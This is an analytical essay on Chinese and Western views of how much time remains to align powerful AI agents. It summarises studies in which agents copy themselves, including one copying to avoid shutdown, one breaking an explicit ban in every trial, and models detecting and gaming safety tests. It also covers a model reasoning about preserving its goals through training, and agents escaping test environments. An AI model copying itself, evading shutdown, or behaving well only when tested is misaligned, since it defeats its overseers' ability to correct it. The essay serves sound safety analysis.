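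Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, goes further, saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they can "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). He has a point, because researchers can't study a fault in their own models if those models are too weak to show it. But they could study it in foreign models first, and speeding up would leave less time to align powerful agents.

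| Person or body | Premises accepted | What is missing or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | 3 and 4; would slow down | Sets no deadline |
| Andrew Yao | 2 and 4; signed a call to prepare before capabilities emerge | Doesn't say how long alignment takes |
| Zhang Hongjiang | 2; would start work now | Doesn't say that agents will resist |
| TC260 | 1, 2 and 4 | Puts development first |
| Xi Jinping | 2; wants to prevent loss of control | Doesn't say that safety must come first |
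| Huang Tiejun | 4, in his 2021 paper | Expected AGI around 2045; would build defences faster |
| CAICT | 4, as a distant possibility | Gives it medium-to-low priority |
| Eric Xu | None clearly | Thinks China may need to speed up |

Premise 3 has the least support in China, though the conclusion that time is short depends on it as much as on premise 2. Apart from Zeng, hardly anyone says how long it would take to align powerful agents.

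### A worked example

A common measure of an agent is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that agents now manage 8-hour tasks, and that correction fails once they manage 2,000-hour tasks, which is about a year's work for one person. Because 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048, agents would reach that level after about eight doublings. If *h* is the present task length, *H* is the length at which correction fails and *d* is the doubling time, the time left is

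*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

About 32 months remain if the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every 4 months, and about 56 if it doubles every 7. A safety programme that needs 36 months would finish in time only if the doubling time is longer than about 4.5 months. Doubling times of 4 and 7 months are both realistic, since METR reported in 2025 that task lengths had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and nearer to every 4 months in the most recent models.

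The 2,000-hour threshold is invented. Nobody knows where correction would fail, so this table tries other values.

| Correction fails at | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 24 months left | 42 months left |
| 2,000 hours | 32 months left | 56 months left |
| 10,000 hours | 41 months left | 72 months left |

Raising the threshold 20-fold, from 500 to 10,000 hours, adds only 17 months at the faster speed. The doubling time matters more, because the time left is proportional to it. If all three thresholds were equally likely, a 36-month programme would have a one-in-three chance of succeeding at the faster speed and would always succeed at the slower one. Shortening it to 30 months would raise its chance at the faster speed to two in three.

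If AI speeds up AI research, as TC260 suspects, each doubling could also take less time than the one before. If the first took 7 months and each later one was 10% shorter than the last, the time left would fall from 56 months to about 40. The programme would still succeed, but with 4 months to spare instead of 20.

People may not lose the ability to correct agents all at once. An agent might hide faults in computer code but not in an email, or deceive an ordinary customer but not a specialist. Task length also measures an agent's capability, not its inclination to resist correction. Zhang Bo's remark that people have already lost control of rudimentary systems suggests that the loss is gradual. Huang Tiejun similarly distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from fertiliser. If people lose control gradually,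 there would be no single deadline for aligning agents and no obvious moment to stop development.

Chinese companies might expect to have more time than American ones. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can use American alignment work. In the example, a lab six months behind would have 38 months at the faster speed, just enough for the programme. But being behind only helps if the Americans publish their methods and the methods suit Chinese models. It won't help if American agents escape control first.

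### What agents did when told to copy themselves

An agent that can copy itself to another machine would be harder to correct, because the copy would keep running after someone shut down the original. Most Chinese experiments on premise 4 have therefore tested copying.

In December 2024, the Fudan team published its first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024). The team told two agents to copy themselves and left them to work out how. The agent running on Meta's Llama model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one running on Alibaba's Qwen model in 9 of 10. Neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, an agent suspected a technical conflict and ended the attempt by shutting down the program running its own model, a mistake that an agent trying to survive would presumably have taken more care to avoid.

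The researchers also reported that an agent had copied itself to avoid shutdown. They had added code that detected a shutdown and instructed the agent to copy itself first. A malicious user could arrange the same thing, but the agent was following an instruction.

Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems ten times each for the 2025 study. Eleven produced a separate, working copy of themselves at least once. The best succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in 3 of 10. Systems with higher general ability scores succeeded more often, with a correlation of about 0.69. This supports a link between premises 2 and 4, since the ability to copy seems to come with general progress, without special training.

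The other 21 systems may still have been capable, because a system with a 26% chance of success per trial would fail all ten trials about 5% of the time. The models all date from January 2025 or earlier, so more systems would probably pass today.

But the researchers made the task easier than a real escape. They gave the agents access to the target machine and let them run without interference, so the agents didn't need to pay for hardware or avoid a security team. They also mainly chose models with open weights. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet could copy its code, but the copy would stop working if the company switched off the model.

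### What agents did without being told to copy

One case in the 2025 study looks more worrying. The researchers gave a Qwen-based agent a file describing an upgrade that would permanently shut down the old version because of its "self-replication risk". They asked the agent to analyse the file and try to keep the system running during the upgrade. The agent decided that a shutdown would interrupt its work, and copied itself to another server.

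Nobody told the agent to copy itself, but Pan and colleagues gave it a reason to stay running and a document that mentioned copying. They describe one such trial with one model. An obedient agent might have done the same if it took "keep the system running" literally, and the trial included some of the nudging that Knight described to WIRED. The trial still shows how premise 4 could come true without malice, because an ordinary instruction gave the agent a reason to work around a shutdown.

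Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a larger test in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025). They gave 21 models realistic jobs running an online service, with ten trials in each setting. In one job, the agent had to keep the service fast while the number of users rose and fell. It could add copies of itself to share the work, but the instructions didn't mention copying. Chen and colleagues, at the same laboratory, used this approach in their 2025 risk assessment to learn what triggers copying as well as whether models can do it.

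More than half of the models showed a strong tendency to make too many copies. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both completed the job every time, but Qwen made 66 copies over ten trials and exceeded the required number in all of them, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded it. OpenAI's GPT-4o exceeded the number only once but made 38 copies in total. If two copies per trial were enough, as the Claude results suggest, GPT-4o must have made at least 20 in that single trial, a rare but large failure that an average would hide.

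This job was less sinister than the word "self-replication" suggests. Human engineers normally fix an overloaded service by adding copies, and they also add too many to be safe. The copies stayed on machines the agents had permission to use. The second job was closer to the fear in premise 4. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the researchers reduced the resources the agent needed to operate and watched whether it copied itself in response. Zhang and colleagues report that pressure to survive can trigger aggressive copying. But when they added a threat of shutdown to the first job, the two models that had made too many copies made fewer.

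A less prominent result bears more directly on correction. The researchers repeated the first job with four models and an explicit ban on using the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini nearly did. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the ban in every trial, but it gets a perfect score for restraint because it never made more copies than it needed. The ban conflicted with the job, so the agent had to disobey one instruction or the other. But if developers want people to be able to stop an agent, it should probably put a ban ahead of finishing the job.

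These experiments show that agents have some of the abilities they would need to resist correction, and that some agents put a task ahead of a restriction. None of the experiments shows an agent that understood that people wanted to correct it and resisted for long.

### Do corrections last?

Premise 1 also requires that changes to a model persist. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Peking University tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, then align it with far fewer examples. The researchers found that training a model back towards an earlier stage was easier than training it forward. Models that had learned a behaviour more thoroughly also lost it faster when trained against it. Both effects were stronger in larger models and in models with more initial training.

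Their explanation is that when new training disturbs a model, the behaviour with the least data behind it degrades most. A model stores a compressed version of what it has learned, and the alignment examples are a tiny share of that.

"Resist" is a metaphor, because the models weren't trying to do anything and changed only when someone retrained them. The models were also small by today's standards. Still, the finding supports premise 3, because it suggests that current alignment is shallow. It matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Another team from Peking University and Tsinghua is trying to make corrections permanent by erasing harmful knowledge so that retraining can't restore it. They tested this on knowledge, such as facts about hazardous substances, and it isn't clear that the method would work for goals.

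Developers must also be able to see what needs correcting. Members of the Fudan team (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) noticed that a reasoning model sometimes recognised a safety test without any hint and then behaved more safely. *Evaluation Faking* reports that reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models, and that larger models changed their behaviour more. When the researchers gave a system a simple memory, it became 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test, and its safety score rose by 19%.

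The models did this unprompted, but that doesn't prove they wanted to deceive anyone. They may simply have learned that questions which look like tests call for caution. Either way, a good score would overstate how safely a model behaves with real users. If more capable models recognise tests more often, their faults will become harder to detect as they become more dangerous.

The most direct evidence about a Chinese model comes from Apollo Research, a British safety group. Its October 2026 paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reports that Zhipu's model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

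Training corrects a model by rewarding good behaviour, and a model that reasons this way could undermine that correction. If it behaves well during training to protect its goals, the reward may leave them unchanged. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. But the model reasoned this way only occasionally, its goals seemed harmless, and researchers could read its reasoning. Developers can catch this early while models' reasoning is still readable, which suggests that there is still time to align powerful agents.

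### Can the state pull the plug?

Many people in China would reply that the state can always switch off a dangerous agent. The Straits Times describes a possible response in Beijing: "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". Few governments could do this as quickly. But as Labenz noted, a model removed from Chinese networks would remain available abroad.

The objection is strongest for the most capable agents, since these usually need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. It is weaker for small models. The 14-billion-parameter model that copied itself at Fudan would fit on a personal computer, and the authorities can't inspect every computer in China, but a model that small is probably much less dangerous.

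Shutting down most copies might not be enough. Suppose an agent and all its copies each made one new copy a day and always found a machine to run on. After ten days there would be 1,024. If the authorities then destroyed 90%, about 100 would survive, and there would be 1,024 again in less than four days. Real agents would soon run short of suitable machines, so the growth would slow. Still, the example shows why early detection matters more than a powerful off switch, since the authorities would have had only one agent to find on the first day.

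The switch also becomes more disruptive to use. China wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services, and cutting power or networks would stop those too. An official who only suspected that an agent was misbehaving would have a good reason to wait.

Yoshua Bengio, who founded the International Dialogues with Yao and others, gave another reply at a UN meeting in September 2026. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports his view that an AI is seriously dangerous only if it has the wrong goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act. A shutdown changes only the surroundings. Bengio considers it "almost certain" that some AIs will get through people's defences if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved. They might do so by persuading a person, and even the best switch depends on someone willing to use it.

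China's preparations don't yet justify such a confident objection. In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies, which set four levels of severity and recommend responses such as suspending a service and retraining the model. The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but, according to AI Safety in China, not loss of control. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of a dangerous AI system, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. A report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference proposes international procedures for halting risky experiments. Both proposals would help people act before an agent escapes, when a shutdown is most likely to work.

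### Will AGI come slowly, through robots?

Another objection is that there is plenty of time. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, writing for ChinaTalk, finds that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn in the physical world. Developers would first build a model that understands images as well as language and can predict how its surroundings will change. They would then put it in a robot and train it further on the results of the robot's actions. Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes this as a closed loop. Andrew Yao considers robots crucial for AI to understand the physical world, and Zhou Bowen puts physical interaction at the last stage of AGI.

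This loop would be slow because a robot can't make things fall faster or metal cool sooner. American lab leaders expect AI to write the code for better AI, which could happen as fast as software runs. Qian thinks China's shortage of chips encourages the Chinese theory, since under that theory factories and robots matter more than computing power. The shortage gives people a motive to believe the theory, but that doesn't make it wrong.

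The window argument doesn't depend on AGI, so it can hold even if they are right about AGI. An agent can hide a fault, copy a program or break into a server without a body. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face entirely through software. So even if AGI is decades away, people could lose the ability to correct software agents much sooner.

Qian also warns that Chinese labs do software work similar to that of American labs but give it other names. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that records how agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute claims the system discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither described this as recursive self-improvement.

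These claims don't mean that either laboratory has a runaway process. Suppose that coding takes half of a research team's time, and that AI does 80% of it instantly. Each project would still take 60% as long, so the team would work about 1.7 times as fast. That gain is large but far from a runaway process, though it may be enough for the window argument to hold. If agents' progress sped up by the same factor, a 7-month doubling time would fall to about 4 months, which is the difference between success and failure in the worked example.

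### Can developers correct agents as they go?

Software companies rarely make a product perfectly safe before releasing it. They fix faults as they find them, and developers could do the same with agents. TC260 takes roughly this approach when it calls for "agile governance", with close monitoring, quick responses and continual adjustment. It revises its framework every year. In the worked example, the length of the tasks that agents can complete would grow eightfold between revisions at the faster speed and about threefold at the slower one, so a year may be too long between updates.

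More frequent correction would help, but only while premise 1 remains true. Developers who fix faults as they appear are assuming that faults will keep appearing where people can see them. That is a reasonable assumption for most of today's faults. Thorbecke reports that a recent DeepSeek paper, with Liang Wenfeng among its authors, calls the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy", so even a company that says little about safety in public recognises that something needs fixing.

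In the best version of this objection, developers don't need to know the threshold in advance. They could test each new agent for deception and resistance, and stop if the results got worse. The tests would then have to give reliable warning. The Fudan work on test recognition is a problem for this plan, because the agents developers most need to be warned about may behave best in the test. Developers would have to combine tests with other evidence, such as records of what agents do in ordinary use.

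Stronger AI might also do much of the alignment work itself. In the worked example, AI that doubled the speed of safety research would cut the programme from 36 months to 18, well within the 32 months available. But the same AI would probably speed up capability research too, so it would make the deadline easier to meet only if it sped up safety research more. If it doubled the speed of both, the 18-month programme would have only 16 months and would still fail.

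Safety research may benefit less, because some of it can't be sped up. If 12 of the 36 months were spent watching how agents behave over long periods, doubling the speed of the rest would only shorten the programme to 24 months. Developers could change the balance by choosing what their AI works on, a decision that is as much about money and staff as about technical questions.

People also need to check what the AI assistant produces, and the Chinese studies of AI debates and critiques were meant to make this easier. An assistant with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successors, so an early mistake might matter more when AI does the alignment.

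### Could haste fix the wrong values?

If developers have only a few years, they may align agents with whatever values are easiest to specify. In China, these would probably be the values that companies already test for. According to Concordia AI's summary of CAICT's 2025 report, foreign safety tests emphasise advanced risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. A rushed programme could produce agents that reliably follow the current rules on political content and are hard to change later. Rushed American developers could make a similar mistake by aligning agents with the preferences of a few companies.

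The window argument, though, only requires agents that accept correction, so that people can change their minds without having to settle on final values. Zhou Bowen's team proposes something similar in its paper on the 45-degree law, where a model keeps revising its understanding of what people value. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares this with Stuart Russell's idea that an AI should remain uncertain about human preferences, and finds that the team's proposal points to areas of research without giving a detailed plan.

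An agent that accepts every correction will also accept bad ones. It would obey a thief who stole it, or a government that wanted to use it against its own citizens. An AI with its own moral sense, which is Zeng's ideal, might refuse such orders, but it might also refuse a correction it needed. Developers have to choose how much an agent should defer and to whom, and they would have less time to decide if the window is short.

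## How do Chinese views compare with those in Western labs?

Western developers also disagree about how much an agent should defer to people. It is fairer to compare Chinese and Western views among people in similar jobs. People often compare an essay by a chief executive in San Francisco with a young engineer's puzzled reaction in Beijing, and attribute the whole difference to nationality.

### Scientists

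Chinese and Western views differ least among senior scientists. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have signed the same warnings as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and both China and the West have eminent sceptics. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, said in 2024 that researchers needed a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before trying to control machines much smarter than people. He doubts that language models alone can reach human-level intelligence, and wants machines to learn how the physical world works. Gao Wen and the Chinese scientists who expect AGI to come through robots would probably agree with much of this.

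Western specialists in AI safety disagree about the risk of a misaligned AI taking over. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews conducted for the American group FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven people accepted the takeover story to some degree, and two rejected it. The other eight may not have discussed it, so the share who accepted it could be anywhere from 41% to 88%. McLean chose senior people who had varied opinions and were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, but nobody from MIRI, the institute that campaigns against superintelligence, was available.

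No known study has asked Chinese safety researchers the same questions. Some of McLean's interviewees thought their own field had been too insular, relied too much on theory or put people off with extreme views. They would probably sympathize with a Chinese researcher who finds talk of doom unhelpful. The professor who told Labenz that colleagues don't compare their odds of doom could hold that view, and still might seem unworried by American standards.

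### Company heads

The contrast between company heads is sharper, at least in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he writes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. His second reason is the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet as a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

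Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. Eric Xu of Huawei reasons similarly that Chinese developers may need to speed up to feel the risks. The two differ mainly on whether the models they know are capable enough yet to learn this from. Chinese models may have reached that point too, since Kimi K3 got round a British test environment in August.

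On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

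No Chinese company head is known to have published anything as detailed.

| Company head | Danger described | Restraint supported |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Self-improving AI and swarms of agents that escape control | A slower pace, but no pause |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | People losing control of the future | Shared limits on capability, which can loosen |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Existential risk from superintelligence | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
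| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Rarely any | None known |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | "Untrustworthy" agents, in a paper he co-wrote | None known |

Zhang has endorsed a stricter limit than Amodei has. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". But Zhipu has given up little so far as a result of Zhang's signature. OpenAI, by contrast, says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The nearest Chinese equivalent is Moonshot's decision to cut its model's hacking skills.

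### Staff

By late July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, a minority of the companies' staff, had asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing down, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Chinese engineers are not known to have made a similar request, but petitioning their government in public would be much riskier for them, so the lack of a petition is weak evidence about how many of them are worried.

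On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but express fear in private. Visitors to Chinese labs found no such gap between private and public alarm. Coxon is a single witness who had just left in protest. Some of his former colleagues are open about their fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the danger above 10% within ten years.

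In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) dismisses such warnings as Anthropic's marketing. That is a reasonable suspicion about a company preparing to sell shares, but it doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his job there.

### How near, and how sudden?

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei suggested that AI could be "better than humans at essentially everything" within perhaps two years, Semafor reports. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. One of the four found it plausible that the change from a recognisable world to uncontrolled superhuman systems would take less than a month, and another expected it to take several months to a couple of years.

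Chinese developers talk less than Western labs about when AGI will arrive. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that they are more concerned with practical applications than with AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every safety incident and solved mathematics problem as a sign that AGI is close, while China's leaders assess new evidence without assuming this.

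People with different expectations can rationally draw different conclusions from the same event. Suppose an American engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near and a Chinese official thinks there is a 5% chance. Then an AI does something that would be four times as likely if AGI were near as if it were not. The engineer should now be 80% sure and the official about 17%. They would need to see several more such events before they came close to agreeing.

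Chinese and Western views may be converging. Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier on this, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. Thompson also notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people. China's latest governance framework says that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress.

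Beliefs about how suddenly AI will advance also affect how people see the competition between the United States and China. If AI can leap to superintelligence, a lead of a few months could be decisive. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued along these lines, according to Sheehan, who doubts it. If progress is gradual, being six months behind matters much less. Labenz says that nobody he met in China described AI as a race.

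### Should developers debate the consequences?

Staff at American labs publicly argue about the future of humanity, while most of the young Chinese engineers whom visitors met left such questions to the government. Developers' views matter because developers often see a fault before anyone else. If they think the consequences are someone else's responsibility, regulators will learn only what companies choose to report.

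But debate doesn't guarantee restraint. The companies whose staff talk most about catastrophe also build the most capable models, and Amodei says they have been moving faster since the summer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. He agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Chinese engineers who say that companies shouldn't decide these questions have a point, though Chinese citizens have much less say than Western citizens over what their government decides.

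### Is the danger in the model or the service?

Much of the dispute over open weights is about where to put the safeguards, which The Cognitive Revolution discusses as "service-level risk". China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt models that developers use only for research. This approach makes sense if the danger depends on how people use a model. The same model may be harmless in a translation app but dangerous with access to a power station's controls, so regulators should check the app and the power station.

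Western safety researchers more often see the model itself as the source of danger. If a model can plan a cyberattack, that ability is in its weights, whatever service someone builds on it. Rules that covered only public services would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to examine how companies train models, as well as the finished products.

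Publishing a model's weights makes the safeguards on a company's own service less effective. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack and the company's chatbot refuses 95% of them, so 50 get help. If the company also publishes the weights, and 200 of the 1,000 can run the model at home without safeguards, those 200 get help along with 5% of the other 800, for a total of 240. Raising the chatbot's refusal rate to 99% would only reduce the total to 208.

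Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can study the models, defenders can use them when closed models refuse to help, and users don't depend on a foreign company that might cut them off. Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, calls China the leading provider of "global AI public goods" for this reason. Publishing weights also helps a company that is behind win users, so Chinese developers would have a motive to do it even if the safety arguments were weak.

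The dispute over open models is only partly between China and the West. The American chipmaker Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, while Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement in London that would let governments delay open releases. When McLean's interviewees described how humanity might end, four blamed carelessness by the companies building closed models, and only one was more worried about misuse of open ones.

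OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Brockman describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most advanced AI can help defenders. Huang Tiejun's call to build stronger shields is similar. If open models are six months behind, defenders have about six months to fix the flaws found with the best closed models before anyone can look for them with an open one. For now, Beijing seems likely to keep allowing open releases. Concordia AI wrote in October that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open weights.

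### Rules or good character?

Most Chinese safety researchers seem to want AI that reliably follows clear rules. Anthropic relies more on character. In its constitution, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, though it includes some absolute prohibitions. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude judges that doing so would be ethical. OpenAI's equivalent document puts more weight on a hierarchy in which the company's instructions outrank those of developers and users.

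Zeng Yi wants AI to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, whereas Anthropic wants AI to have good character within limits that people can enforce. Anthropic is therefore closer than Zeng to most of his Chinese colleagues on this question.

Rules are easier to test, since a researcher can tell an agent to stop and see whether it does. But they can't cover every situation, and an agent may break them. Claude Sonnet 4 ignored an explicit ban in every trial of a Shanghai experiment. Good character might cover new situations, but it is hard to distinguish from behaviour that is good only during a test. Anthropic's constitution already combines the two approaches to some extent. The preference for rules in China may come partly from years of training models to comply with content regulations, but this is a guess.

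### Who should set the limits?

Chinese companies expect the state to set limits, while US companies propose their own and leave many of the details unspecified. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

OpenAI does suggest a measure, called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next words in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

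(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. But language models have for years predicted text better than people do, so the score can't directly show when a model surpasses people at planning or deception.

OpenAI's proposal closely resembles Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law. Both would let AI become more capable only as it becomes safer, and both need a measure of capability that people trust. OpenAI avoids one problem with Zhou's law by asking what safeguards each threshold requires, instead of expecting safety and capability to rise at the same rate. OpenAI also says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a better basis for a limit than perplexity alone.

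American companies are also moving towards the Chinese view that governments should be involved. In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on standards and speed limits with their governments' support, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. In November he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

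Some of this is already law in California, where SB 53, a 2025 act, makes large AI developers assess catastrophic risks and report on them. But neither country is known to have a legal limit on self-improvement. Amodei has published an outline of one, though he can't impose it on his competitors. The Chinese government has the authority to set a limit but hasn't published any.

### What both sides worry about

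Chinese and Western AI leaders agree most clearly about agents. The OpenAI incident alarmed Amodei, Zhang Hongjiang and a commentator on the Party's theory journal, and all three saw that nobody had designed the agents to be malicious. Both sides also fear that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI. Chinese and Western scientists put this danger first in their London statement.

Leaders on both sides also agree that competition makes AI more dangerous. Zheng Nanning said in 2025 that rushing to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight. Amodei said in 2017 that "technology races can raise the risk of safety catastrophes", and in a recent essay he warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". This agreement doesn't make the race easier to stop, because each side can blame the other for it.

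Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that projects associated with the Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". That description is generous, given that the same essay discussed the Hugging Face break-in. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey China's government well enough to dominate other countries. Both fears can be reasonable if they apply to different outcomes, but they call for different policies.

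The size of the American lead limits how much time this plan can gain. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If China is six months behind, American companies could slow down by only six months before losing their lead, and the rest of that year or two would have to come from an agreement with China. Yet Amodei lists global coordination as his last step and wants export controls, which make an agreement harder to reach.

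Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*) thinks many years are necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. On this view, Chinese leaders' beliefs matter even more.

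### Differences within each country

Amodei and Lifland both fear losing control of AI, but Amodei rejects a pause and Lifland wants one immediately. Even Altman and Brockman, who wrote their proposal together, differ about the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, though Huang has a financial interest in selling chips. In China, Zhang Peng would ban superintelligence for now, while Eddie Wu wants to build it.

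OpenAI and Anthropic may account for much of the American lead on safeguards. In Concordia AI's 2025 tests, only their models consistently did well at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's index, as the Chinese companies did. The gap between xAI and Zhipu is much smaller than the gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Other American models could still have outscored most Chinese ones in Concordia AI's tests, which cover only one kind of safeguard. But the pattern suggests that "American" safety practices are largely those of two companies, and a policy change at either could remove much of the difference.

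### Which explanations have evidence?

China and the United States differ in so many ways that almost any difference could seem to explain why their developers think differently. One way to test an explanation is to check whether it also fits the differences in views among developers within each country.

The state's role in setting limits passes this test best. Engineers told separate groups of visitors that safety was the government's job, and companies publish equally little whether or not their leaders are worried. Tse says China's technology and policy circles are closely linked, whereas he sees a large gap between Silicon Valley and Washington. He thinks this may give Chinese developers more consistent views on policy. The state's role explains why developers defer, but it doesn't show what they would think if asked to decide for themselves.

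There is good evidence that chips are scarce in China, but much less that this shapes beliefs about AI. Labenz notes that Moonshot had to suspend new paid subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power. If scarcity made people doubt a rapid, software-driven path to AGI, the companies with the most chips should believe in it most. Wu, at the comparatively well-supplied Alibaba, talks about self-improving superintelligence, but so, in effect, does Liang at the much smaller DeepSeek. China also declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when Washington allowed their sale in 2025, which might mean it wasn't racing to AGI, or just that it didn't want to depend on American suppliers.

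China's strength in robotics is a weaker explanation, and for now it is conjecture. Zilan Qian suggests that people may imagine a future that suits what their country already does well. That is plausible, but LeCun reached a similar view about learning from the physical world while working for an American social media company. That view also has technical arguments behind it, which scientists could find convincing whether or not their country makes robots.

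The shortage of independent safety nonprofits has clearer effects. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators such as METR working inside companies, and China has few organisations outside the state and universities that could do the same. But Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, helps companies write safety frameworks and takes part in setting national standards. In late 2025 Tse counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several papers on AI safety. The shortage helps explain who tests models and who organises petitions. It less clearly explains what engineers believe, because Western nonprofits may be a result of widespread worry as well as a cause of it.

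Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that people building AI in the West had been deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when they were young. He named Iain M. Banks, who wrote novels about a comfortable society run by benevolent superintelligent machines. Schneider called this "sort of a hot take", and nobody seems to have tested it. There is also some evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers read different things. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, they have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and many younger ones follow the debate on X. Zhipu's showroom has a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chinese researchers may have read the same books without building a career or a social circle around them.

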